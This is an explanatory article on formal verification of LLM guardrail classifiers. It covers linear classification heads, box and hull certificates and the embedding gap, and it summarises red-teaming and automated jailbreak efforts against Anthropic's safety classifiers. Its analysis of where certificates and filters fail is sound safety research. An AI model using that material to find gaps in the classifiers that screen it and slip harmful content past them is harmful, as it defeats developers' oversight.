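# Formal verification of LLM guardrail classifiers: what certificates of harm coverage can and cannot establish

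## Guardrail classifiers and what a formal certificate asserts

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores text for harm and blocks it when the score passes a set threshold. It runs alongside a large language model and checks users' prompts, the model's responses, or both. Developers already train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are unusual phrasings that get around the refusal. A separate classifier gives the developer a second chance to stop the exchange. Some guardrails are little more than hand-written rules, but many newer ones are language models trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text.

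Developers judge these classifiers mainly by testing them, and the tests vary. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that no common standard exists for evaluating them. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Engineers already use it for hardware, software and network protocols. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies it to guardrail classifiers and claims to be the first to do so. Its proof is about vectors inside the classifier, and it is difficult to work out what that establishes about harmful text.

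### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a user types "You can't trust anyone from that country." Software first splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models, then assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each vector, so the vector for "trust" comes to reflect the "can't" before it.

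A classifier needs one score for the whole text, so it uses one vector from the last layer. In BERT, an older Google model in which every position draws on every other, that vector comes from the first position, which holds a special marker instead of a word. In OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama, each position draws only on the text up to that point, so the vector comes from the final token, the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. This vector is called the text's representation. It has d entries, where d is in the thousands for large models.

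What remains is the classification head, and it is tiny by comparison. It multiplies each entry of the representation x by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. The total is the logit:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. In a made-up example with a three-entry representation (0.5, −1, 2), weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and a bias of −0.5, the logit is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. The classifier would block this prompt if the threshold were 0.80 but allow it if the threshold were 0.85.

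Because the sigmoid rises whenever z rises, the score exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the logit exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 1.39 for τ = 0.80. The head divides the space of representations with a single flat boundary, and the classifier flags everything on one side and passes everything on the other. The transformer does the earlier step of placing insults on one side and recipes on the other.

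Changing the threshold moves the decision boundary without changing its orientation. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026. It explained that it had set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, because classifiers miss some harmful requests and determined users can trick them.

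### A guardrail in deployment

Working guardrails can use more than a single model with a single score, as Anthropic's current design does. Its developers write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block, and generate synthetic training examples from it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange. The probe has the same form as the head above, a weighted sum and a sigmoid, but it reads vectors that the protected model already computes, and it updates its score as the response grows. If that score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a further-trained version of Claude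 Haiku 4.5, which reads the response together with the prompt. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Over a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic tested the system by recruiting people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they had found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The number of failed attacks depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. No one found a universal jailbreak in the bounty program for an earlier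 two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program broke that version with considerable effort and automated tools. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had attempted the same eight bounty questions against three generations of its production biology classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings of question and classifier, taking a day or two each, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

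### What red-teaming and verification each establish

Red-teaming and verification results differ in logical form. A clean red-teaming result means that particular people tried particular attacks and none worked. It establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible" (Kezins et al.). A clean verification result means that the score f(x) is above τ for every point x in the set R. R can be infinite because a verifier does not check the points one at a time. Similarly, a line of algebra proves that x² + 1 is not negative for any real x, while testing a million values only makes the claim plausible.

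Someone has to define R before anything can be proved, because a proof needs a specification, which is a set of inputs together with the behavior required on all of them. For a guardrail, the specification people want is "flag every harmful text", but nobody knows how to define the set of harmful texts mathematically, and developers keep revising what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the constitution behind the company's biology classifier and retraining the classifier. A proof about "harmful biology text" would therefore have needed a new definition midway through the summer. The update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions that the launch version had blocked.

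Kezins and colleagues use examples in place of the missing definition. They start with a construction set, which is a collection of prompts already labeled harmful. They compute each prompt's representation and draw a shape around the resulting points. That shape is the harmful region, R, and the required behavior is that the classifier flag every point inside it.

The names of the verdicts trip up most newcomers, because the good-sounding one is bad. A verifier looks for failure. The question that goes into it is whether some point x in R has a score at or below the threshold, and in the vocabulary of logic a question of this sort is satisfiable if such a point exists. So:

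- SAT means that at least one point in the region escapes the classifier. Certification fails.
- UNSAT means that no point in the region escapes. The region is certified.

A SAT verdict means the classifier fails the check because at least one point in R escapes it, whether or not any sentence in any language has that point as its representation. An UNSAT verdict means that no point in R escapes, so how much it establishes depends on how large R is. If R contains only a single harmful prompt that the classifier happens to catch, the verdict is UNSAT but establishes very little.

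A verifier is sound if it never certifies a region that contains an escaping point, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict rather than answering "unknown". Soundness alone is not enough, since a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, classify existing tools by completeness and separate out the probabilistic ones, which give up strict soundness and may return a wrong verdict with a very small probability, typically 0.01%. For the boxes that Kezins and colleagues draw, a closed-form check of the head is both sound and complete, and it takes one pass over the weights.

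Soundness means that the verdict follows correctly from the chosen region R. It does not guarantee that R was well chosen or that the system around the classifier uses it correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant for internal use kept Anthropic's blocking classifiers from running on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A certificate for those classifiers would have remained true throughout that period, even though they were not screening this traffic.

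### Why the standard recipe fails for text

Early work on neural network verification focused on images, where R is fairly easy to choose. An image is already a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color. If each number in a photograph of a stop sign can change by at most ε, the possible results form an ε-ball (strictly a cube, because the limit applies to each number separately), and every point in it is a valid image. If ε is small enough, they all look like the same stop sign to a person. So "the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in this ball" is a useful statement about stop signs.

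Text is discrete, so no sentence lies a thousandth of the way from "trust" to "distrust". One can instead draw a ball around a sentence's vector, but Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Smaller balls are easier to verify but tend to contain almost no sentences besides the one at the center.

Sentences whose vectors are close together can also differ in meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a human. One such question in their data reads "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" They asked a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. If the vectors of both sentences fall inside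 one verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat the second as the same kind of question as the first. This mismatch between a region of vectors and the meanings of the texts it is supposed to represent is called the embedding gap, and it can affect any certificate of this type.

Even if the first obstacle were overcome, exact verification would still be hard to apply to transformers. The most exact verifiers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Reluplex and its successor Marabou encode a neural network as such constraints. They suit networks made of piecewise linear units, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so a hundred of them allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and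 the solver must rule out most of these early. A transformer has far more units than that, and its attention layers multiply activations together and take exponentials, which are not piecewise linear operations. Kezins and colleagues regard exact solving as intractable for deep transformers.

The usual alternative is faster but less exact. For each layer, the verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, rather than the exact set of outputs, and passes that range to the next layer. Each range is somewhat wider than it needs to be, and the excess compounds. After many attention layers, the verifier may be able to prove only that the final score lies between 0.01 and 0.99, which is too wide a range to determine the classifier's decision.

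Kezins and colleagues avoid both obstacles by leaving the transformer out of the proof. They define the region directly in the space of last-layer representations and verify only the head, which makes the arithmetic easy. They acknowledge that the result carries no guarantee about the transformer that produces the representations, and they consider end-to-end analysis an open problem. They assume that prompts with similar meanings end up close together in the last layer, so that a region around known harmful prompts will also contain unseen ones.

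### Three toxicity classifiers

Kezins and colleagues tested the method on three guardrail classifiers they trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two are small models from 2018 and 2019. The Llama model has eight billion parameters, which they present as realistic in scale. They trained all three on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset made for training guardrails, and each classifier ends in the weighted sum and sigmoid described above. BERT was trained for two passes over the data and the others for one. For Llama, they trained only a small set of added weights instead of retraining the full model. None of the three classifiers is used in a product, and a deployed system that combines two models and scores a response as it is generated is more complicated to certify.

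They evaluated the classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 benign records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, much of it implicit and free of slurs. "Harm" in their experiments therefore means this kind of toxicity, and does not include weapons or self-harm. They report AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful record scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. BERT reached 0.956, GPT-2 0.823 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.994.

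They then fixed two thresholds for each classifier. Their "optimal" threshold maximizes Youden's J, which is the share of harmful records flagged plus the share of benign records passed, minus one. Their "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful record in the evaluation set, so no harmful record in that set is missed. The table gives the results. Kezins and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged records that are harmful, and the last column is calculated from it.

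| Classifier | Threshold | Classifier recall | Harmful records missed (of 100) | Benign records blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | optimal, 0.48 | 0.86 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT | pessimistic, 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | optimal, 0.37 | 0.85 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | pessimistic, 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both, 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody would deploy the two small models at the pessimistic threshold. At that threshold, GPT-2 catches every harmful record but also blocks 83 of the 100 harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pessimistic threshold is the same as the best-balanced one, which already catches all 100 harmful records.

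These figures should be read with caution because the thresholds come from the same 200 records used to measure recall. The pessimistic threshold is set by the lowest-scoring harmful record, so recall at that threshold is perfect by construction. Another hundred records from ToxiGen could easily have produced a different threshold. At their optimal thresholds, BERT scores 0.86 and GPT-2 scores 0.85, a difference of one record.

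## The proof that one point decides a whole region

The head computes a weighted sum w·x of a representation x, adds a bias b, and flags x exactly when w·x + b > t, where t is the threshold τ converted to a logit. To certify a whole region, it is enough to find its lowest-scoring point and check that the head flags it, because every other point in the region scores at least as high.

### The lowest corner of a box

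The regions that Kezins and colleagues certify exactly are boxes, also called hyper-rectangles. A box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate, which are the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the construction set.

The proof first removes the sigmoid. Its slope at z, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive, so the point with the lowest logit in the box also has the lowest score. The problem is then to minimize a weighted sum.

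That sum has one term wᵢxᵢ per coordinate, and inside a box the coordinates vary independently: picking a value for x₁ puts no limit on x₂. So one can make each term as small as possible on its own. If wᵢ is positive, the smallest value comes from the lower limit lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, it comes from the upper limit uᵢ. Adding these up gives the lowest logit in the box:

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

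The logit reaches this minimum at a corner of the box, x*. If x* scores above τ, so does every other point in the box, because none has a lower logit. A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, roughly 10³⁰¹, and the formula finds the one with the lowest logit from the signs of 1,000 weights.

Their appendix proves only that a passing x* certifies the box, which makes the check sound. The check is also complete because the converse holds. Every coordinate of x* is either lᵢ or uᵢ, so x* lies in the box. If x* scores at or below τ, the box contains an escaping point and the verdict is SAT. The check therefore never returns "unknown", and a failing x* is a real counterexample, not a sign that the bounds were too loose.

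In a made-up example, the head has weights (1, −2), a bias of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, so t = 0. The construction set has three harmful prompts, with representations (1, −1), (3, 2) and (2, 0). Their logits are 5, 1 and 4, and their scores are about 0.99, 0.73 and 0.98, so the classifier flags all three. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 on the first coordinate and from −1 to 2 on the second. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the worst corner is (1, 2). Its logit is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 and its score is about 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the box is SAT.

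None of the three prompts is near that corner, which combines the lowest first coordinate, from (1, −1), with the highest second coordinate, from (3, 2). The nearest prompt is two units away, and the box is only two units wide. The escaping points fill a triangle at the corner, about 4% of the box's area, but one would have been enough for a SAT verdict.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed head rounds its sums. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that existing verifiers bound the output a network would have in full precision, which does not guarantee anything about its output on actual hardware. They built adversarial networks that detect details such as the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A single weighted sum is much less exposed to this problem than a deep network. With 4,096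 entries added in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can shift the logit by at most about 0.025% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. A certificate should survive deployment if z_min exceeds t by comfortably more than that, though lower-precision arithmetic needs a bigger margin.

### Rotating the data and the weights

A box has less empty space in its corners if its sides line up with the data. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the representations before drawing the box, as Casadio and colleagues do. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. These directions are the columns of a matrix V. Each representation x becomes Vᵀx, which lists its coordinates along the new directions, and the weights w become Vᵀw.

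This leaves every score unchanged, because

(Vᵀw)·(Vᵀx) = wᵀVVᵀx = w·x

whenever VVᵀ is the identity matrix, the one that leaves every vector as it was. That is true of any square matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. So the corner formula works with the rotated limits and the rotated weights, and its verdict on the rotated box is exact.

The rotation does change which points the box contains. In the example, the box along the SVD directions runs from about 0.51 to 3.55 on the first axis and from about −1.32 to 0.61 on the second, and the rotated weights are about 0.10 and −2.23. The lowest logit in the box is now about 0.7, so the box is UNSAT. Only the direction of the box's sides has changed, since the classifier and the three prompts are the same.

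Kezins and colleagues state the condition on the rotation as VᵀV = I. For a square matrix this is equivalent to VVᵀ = I, but a matrix with fewer columns than rows can also satisfy it, and then the proof fails. This could easily happen in practice. Software often offers a "thin" SVD, which has no more columns than there are data points, and they allowed clusters as small as 25 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, whose representations have thousands of entries. When V has too few columns, multiplying by VVᵀ discards the part of x outside the chosen directions. If V kept only the first coordinate in the example, the point (1, 2) would have a reduced logit of 1 + 2 = 3, well above the threshold, although its true logit is −1.

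The reduced calculation is still correct for a flat region, which contains only points with no component outside the chosen directions. It is wrong for the region of all points whose reduced coordinates fall within the limits. The discarded coordinates can take any value there, so if any of them has a nonzero weight, the logit can be arbitrarily low. Checking only a new prompt's reduced coordinates tests whether it belongs to this unbounded region, which the certificate does not cover. A full square V avoids the mismatch, though the box then has no thickness in directions where the cluster has no spread.

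### The lowest logit of other shapes

The step that removes the sigmoid works for any region. The region's shape affects only how to minimize w·x, and for several common shapes a short formula from convex geometry gives the minimum.

The logit falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, so its lowest value in a ball with center c and radius r is w·c + b − r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The ε-balls used with images limit each coordinate separately, so the sum of the absolute values of the weights replaces ‖w‖. The classifier's decision is the same across the whole ε-ball if the logit at the center is further from zero than ε times that sum. *LeanVerifier*, a research preview listed in Reservoir, the package index for the Lean proof assistant, checks this condition using exact fractions.

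An ellipsoid is a stretched ball. If the region is every x with (x − c)ᵀM⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix M describes the stretching, then the lowest logit in the region is w·c + b − √(wᵀMw).

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The logit of such an average is the same weighted average of the original points' logits, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. So the lowest logit in the hull occurs at one of the original points.

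The lowest logit over a union of regions is the smallest of the regions' individual minimums. Kezins and colleagues use this to extend their check from one box to several, with one box for each cluster of harmful prompts.

The table applies these formulas to the same head and the same three prompts.

| Region around the three prompts | Lowest logit, in general | In the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
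| Smallest circle | w·c + b − r‖w‖ | −1.03 | SAT |
| Box along the original axes | corner formula | −1 | SAT |
| Box along the SVD directions | corner formula, rotated weights | 0.70 | UNSAT |
| Smallest ellipse | w·c + b − √(wᵀMw) | 0.93 | UNSAT |
| Two boxes, one for (1, −1) and (2, 0), one for (3, 2) | smaller of the two minima | 1 | UNSAT |
| Convex hull | lowest logit of any construction point | 1 | UNSAT |

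Casadio and colleagues rule out convex hulls because the time needed to construct one grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which would be infeasible for thousands of dimensions. Most of that time goes to computing the hull's faces, which they would have needed because they were verifying small feed-forward networks. For a linear head, which is a single weighted sum, one only has to score the construction points and take the lowest score. For 10,000 prompts with a few thousand entries each, this takes tens of millions of multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

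### What a certificate adds to testing the known prompts

Two further results, which Kezins and colleagues do not state, follow from these formulas. Both have short proofs, and they limit how much a certificate for a linear head can add to an ordinary test.

First, the points on the flagged side of the head's flat boundary form a half-space, so a region is certified (UNSAT) exactly when it lies entirely inside that half-space.

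This only restates the definition, but it shows how easily a classifier can pass. The half-space is itself a certified region, the largest possible, and even a head with random weights has such a half-space. A classifier that flags every text passes on any region, though it would be useless in a product. The size of a certified region is therefore no evidence that the classifier is good. The verdict is informative only if someone has drawn the region from harmful text, without using the classifier's boundary to set its limits.

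The second result is that if the classifier misses a harmful prompt in the construction set, any region containing that prompt's representation is SAT, whatever the region's shape. This is because the representation is itself an escaping point. A region can pass only if it leaves that prompt out, which might happen if a clustering method discards outliers.

Now suppose the classifier flags every prompt in the construction set, so all their logits are above t. The lowest logit in the hull is the lowest of these, so it is also above t and the hull is UNSAT. Together, the two cases prove that the hull is UNSAT if and only if the classifier flags every prompt in the construction set.

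A formal certificate for the hull is therefore equivalent to perfect recall on the construction set. The certificate covers infinitely many untested points, but a linear head that flags every prompt in the set must also flag every point in the hull. A developer who has already run the classifier on the set knows, without formal verification, whether the hull can be certified.

Any box, ball or ellipsoid that encloses the construction set also contains its hull, so the lowest logit in the shape is at most the lowest in the hull. If one of these shapes is SAT, then either the classifier misses a known harmful prompt or the shape includes extra space that crosses the boundary, or both. The scores of the construction prompts show whether there are any misses. In the worked example there are none, so the SAT result comes entirely from the empty corner. For the three toxicity classifiers, however,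 Kezins and colleagues found known harmful prompts with scores far below the thresholds.

### Non-convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kezins and colleagues write that tighter non-convex regions could improve coverage but "would forfeit the closed-form monotonicity argument" that lets verification run with little computation.

This claim is too strong. The paper's own multi-box regions are generally non-convex, since a line between two separate boxes passes through the gap between them, yet the closed form still works for them. The monotonicity in question is a property of the sigmoid, which rises with the logit whatever the region's shape.

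Filling in a region's dents and holes does not change its lowest logit. It only adds weighted averages of points already in the region, and the logit of a weighted average is never below the lowest logit among the points averaged. So any region that contains the whole construction set and stays within its hull, however irregular its outline, has the same lowest logit as the construction set and the same verdict as the hull. Removing parts of the hull can change which unseen prompts fall inside the region, and may usefully exclude some harmless ones. But it cannot turn a SAT verdict into an UNSAT one unless it also removes harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

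The remark does apply to regions with no convenient description. If another neural network defines the region, for example as all the points it scores above some level, then finding the lowest logit may be as hard as verifying that network. But finding the lowest logit only requires minimizing a weighted sum over the region, which can be easy even when the region is not convex.

### Which classification heads the proof covers

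The proof requires a score that rises with a single weighted sum of the representation. The linear probes that Cunningham and colleagues use at Anthropic have this form. Their default probe takes as input the activations from every layer, joined into one vector. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, this probe has about 188,000 weights, and the corner formula still takes only one pass over them.

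In deployment, however, the system keeps a running average of these probes' logits as the response grows, so that one odd token does not block a harmless answer. In training, the average covers 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 5 and the other fifteen have −1, the average is −0.625, and the system lets the text through at a threshold of 0.5. A certificate for single-token vectors would apply to the average only if every token in it fell inside the certified region. But harmful responses often begin with harmless text, which Cunningham and colleagues deliberately train the probe to score as harmless.

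Other guardrails compare the probabilities of two words or classes. A two-class softmax turns a "yes" logit and a "no" logit into the score e^(z_yes)/(e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), which equals σ(z_yes − z_no). If both logits are weighted sums of the same representation, their difference is too, with weights w_yes − w_no, so the proof applies unchanged.

Small adjustments to the score can spoil this. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image moderation model that computes its score from the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No". The score includes a temperature, which only rescales the logit, and a constant α, which is added once to the numerator and twice to the denominator. At a threshold of 0.5, α doesn't affect the decision, since the model still flags an image exactly when "Yes" is more likely than "No". At any other threshold, a nonzero α makes the decision depend on each word's absolute likelihood.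 The one-line formula then no longer works, because absolute likelihoods depend on the logits of every other word in the vocabulary.

A head with a hidden layer also needs a more general verifier. Casadio and colleagues describe the usual method, branch and bound. The verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the output and, only if the bounds are inconclusive, splits a ReLU into its two cases. It repeats this until the bounds are conclusive or only linear constraints remain.

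*Llama Guard* (2023) describes OpenAI's moderation service as returning a separate probability for each of eleven categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Suppose a guardrail blocks a text when any category passes its threshold. It then blocks a whole region if one category flags all of it, and the corner formula can check each category in turn. But it also blocks the whole region if different categories flag different parts that together cover it. For a box, this can be checked exactly with a linear program, a standard optimization problem that software solves efficiently, though not by a one-line formula.

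The equivalence between the hull and the construction set also fails here. Suppose each representation has a single coordinate, the violence category flags values above 1, and the self-harm category flags values below −1. Prompts at 2 and −2 are both flagged, but neither category flags the point halfway between them, at 0.

**Ensembles.** If a system averages the logits of two linear heads, the result is another weighted sum, so the proof applies to their joined representations. Anthropic's two-stage design combines logits this way, but its second model only runs after the probe passes a threshold of its own. A region would therefore need two checks, one for each threshold. A box around the joined representations also allows the two models' vectors to vary independently. Because one text determines both vectors, the box may contain many pairs that no text produces.

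Averaging the probabilities instead is much harder to verify. Suppose two heads give the first prompt logits of 4 and −6, and the second −6 and 4. The average score is about 0.49 for both, so a threshold of 0.4 catches them. At the point halfway between the prompts, both logits are −1 and the average score is about 0.27, which is below the threshold. *DELMU* (2018), a study of wireless networks, follows an argument by Udell and Boyd to show that optimizing a sum of sigmoids under linear constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all such problems when the number of sigmoids is large. A verifier can still find each head's lowest score separately and average those scores. This is sound, but it may fail to certify a region that is safe.

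Some newer guardrails lack the kind of fixed head the proof requires. The model in *FlexGuard* (2026) generates harm categories and a numerical risk score as text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which hides part of a conversation and estimates how well a language model can reconstruct it under the label "unsafe" compared with "safe". That comparison involves the whole network. The method reduces to an ordinary guardrail's choice between two labels only when the hidden part is just the verdict.

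*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning and a yes-or-no label, and compares the label's probability with a threshold. If the reasoning comes first, the last step may still be a two-class softmax, and the proof would cover that step. But the input vector to that step then depends on the generated reasoning as well as the prompt. If the model samples its reasoning, the same harmful prompt can produce a vector inside the certified region on one run and outside it on the next.

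## Choosing the shape that stands for harm

The corner formula determines whether any given box can be certified, so a certificate's usefulness depends mostly on how the box is chosen. A useful region contains harmful prompts that nobody used to build it and excludes harmless ones. Enlarging the region helps it cover more unseen harmful prompts, but it also lets in more harmless ones and makes the region harder to certify. Casadio and colleagues measured this tradeoff on small text classifiers before anyone tried the method on guardrails.

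### Boxes around reworded sentences

Kezins and colleagues took the rotated box from ANTONIO, a tool that Casadio and colleagues built. ANTONIO starts from one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generates variants by adding typos, dropping, repeating or reordering words, or changing the tense. It also uses a language model, either Polyjuice or Vicuna, to paraphrase the whole sentence. An embedding model then turns the sentence and its variants into vectors, and the tool draws a box around them. With six variants per sentence, each box contains seven points, and a dataset of 3,400 sentences produces 3,400 boxes.

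The experiments used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 queries, and for half of them a chatbot should disclose (or, in ambiguous cases, may need to disclose) that it is not human. The other has 2,917 queries from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. For both datasets, the classifier is meant to catch sensitive queries before they reach a chatbot, so a miss is worse than a false alarm, as with a guardrail. The classifier is tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, and it reached about 94% test accuracy on both datasets.

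For each type of region, the table gives the share of regions they report as certified and what they call generalisability, the share of newly generated rewordings that fall inside the regions. The results use the incomplete verifier ERAN throughout.

| Regions | Robot queries: certified | Robot queries: rewordings inside | Medical queries: certified | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
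| One box around all sensitive queries, shrunk to exclude the others | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| A cube around each query, ±0.05 on each axis | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| A cube around each query, ±0.005 on each axis | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| A box around each query's rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes are by far the easiest to certify, but they contain almost no rewordings. On the medical data, 989 of them contained ten of 11,209. The classifier's output barely changes within 0.005 of a known query, which makes certification easy, but a typo usually moves the vector further than that on at least one of the 30 axes. Cutting a cube's width by a factor of ten cuts its volume by a factor of 10³⁰. Someone who chose cubes by certified share alone would pick these and get results that Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

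On the robot queries, boxes drawn around rewordings do better than cubes with almost the same average volume. The boxes capture 47.7% of rewordings and the cubes 38.5%, and the complete verifier Marabou certified 11.7% of the boxes but only 1.8% of the cubes. On the medical queries, the boxes are about 200 times larger than the cubes on average and capture practically the same share of rewordings, yet Marabou certified 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the cubes. Volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how many rewordings a shape captures or how often it can be certified.

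Training the classifier on the worst points an attack could find inside the boxes raised the certified share further, to as much as 45.9% on the robot queries and 83.5% on the medical ones. Adding rewordings to the training data did not have this effect, and on the medical queries it reduced the share of certified typo boxes from 64% to 37%.

For these classifiers, the certified share also depends heavily on the verifier. For one network and one set of medical boxes, it was 29% with CORA, 57% with ERAN, 82% with Marabou and 88% with αβ-CROWN. This variation disappears when the verifier checks only a linear head, because the corner formula is exact.

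The coarse regions, which are the closest to those that Kezins and colleagues use, did worst. ERAN never certified the single large box. Casadio and colleagues also split the sensitive queries into 50 to 250 clusters, with one box each, and the certified share never exceeded 6%, even after adversarial training on those boxes. ERAN may have missed some regions that a complete verifier would have certified. The classifier also worked on general-purpose sentence vectors, whereas Kezins and colleagues use representations trained to separate harm. Still, these results gave little reason to expect that one box around 10,000 toxic prompts would be certified.

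### How much unseen text the boxes contain

These tests reword the same queries that the boxes surround, so a high score means that the boxes also cover typos and paraphrases of those queries. It is weaker evidence that they cover queries on new subjects.

Even this is doubtful in a later round of experiments, where Casadio and colleagues counted only rewordings inside certified boxes. Their best figures were 70.6% for the medical queries and 21.7% for the robot ones. Across their models, the share of rewordings captured is very close to the share of boxes certified. For three of the medical models, the pairs are 58.8% and 58.7%, 70.1% and 70.6%, and 20.2% and 20.2%. This would be expected if they counted the same rewordings they had used to draw the boxes, since every box contains the rewordings it was drawn from. The paper uses the same notation for both sets. If the sets are the same,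 these percentages restate the certified share and don't measure anything about unseen text.

A certified box can also contain sentences from the wrong class, which is a practical example of the embedding gap. Casadio and colleagues define embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one such sentence. They tested for it with 40,270 rewordings of ordinary queries from the robot dataset and 12,709 from the medical one. In the worst result, three of 3,400 boxes contained a wrong-class sentence. None of the medical boxes did. The three boxes appear to be certified, but only about 22% of the 3,400 were, so the rate among certified boxes would be about 0.4%. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?"

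That is somewhat reassuring, but embedding error misses one important kind of mistake. It counts rewordings of ordinary queries that fall inside the boxes, on the assumption that every rewording of a sensitive query is still sensitive. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators check this assumption on 50 Vicuna-generated paraphrases of robot queries. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. The box is drawn to include every paraphrase, so mislabeled ones become part of the specification, and embedding error does not count them.

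They tried to remove bad paraphrases by discarding any whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.) With the filter, the certified share rose from 15.9% to 21.9% on the robot queries and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical ones. But as they acknowledge, the filter relies on the embedding whose reliability is in question.

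### Three shapes around 9,900 toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues avoid paraphrasing by building their regions from thousands of prompts already labeled harmful, so no language model can change a prompt's meaning before it is used in the specification. But a single region then has to span the gaps between prompts that have little in common except toxicity.

Before verifying anything, the researchers tested how well each shape represents harm. They built a region of each shape from 9,900 harmful ToxiGen records, then checked which of 100 other harmful records and 100 benign ones fell inside. The region recall is the share of those 100 harmful records that fell inside, and it limits how much a certificate can cover. For the verification, they rebuilt the regions from all 10,000 harmful records, so these regions differ slightly from the ones they tested.

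The paper also reports precision, which ordinarily means the share of records inside the region that are harmful. But it describes precision as the frequency with which benign records are "correctly excluded", which is specificity. The reported numbers are probably ordinary precision and the description a mistake, because the paper also reports F1 scores, which combine recall with ordinary precision. The table shows how many of the 100 benign records would be inside the region under each reading.

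| Region | Region recall | Reported precision | Benign records inside, if precision | Benign records inside, if specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single box | 83% | 56% | about 65 | 44 |
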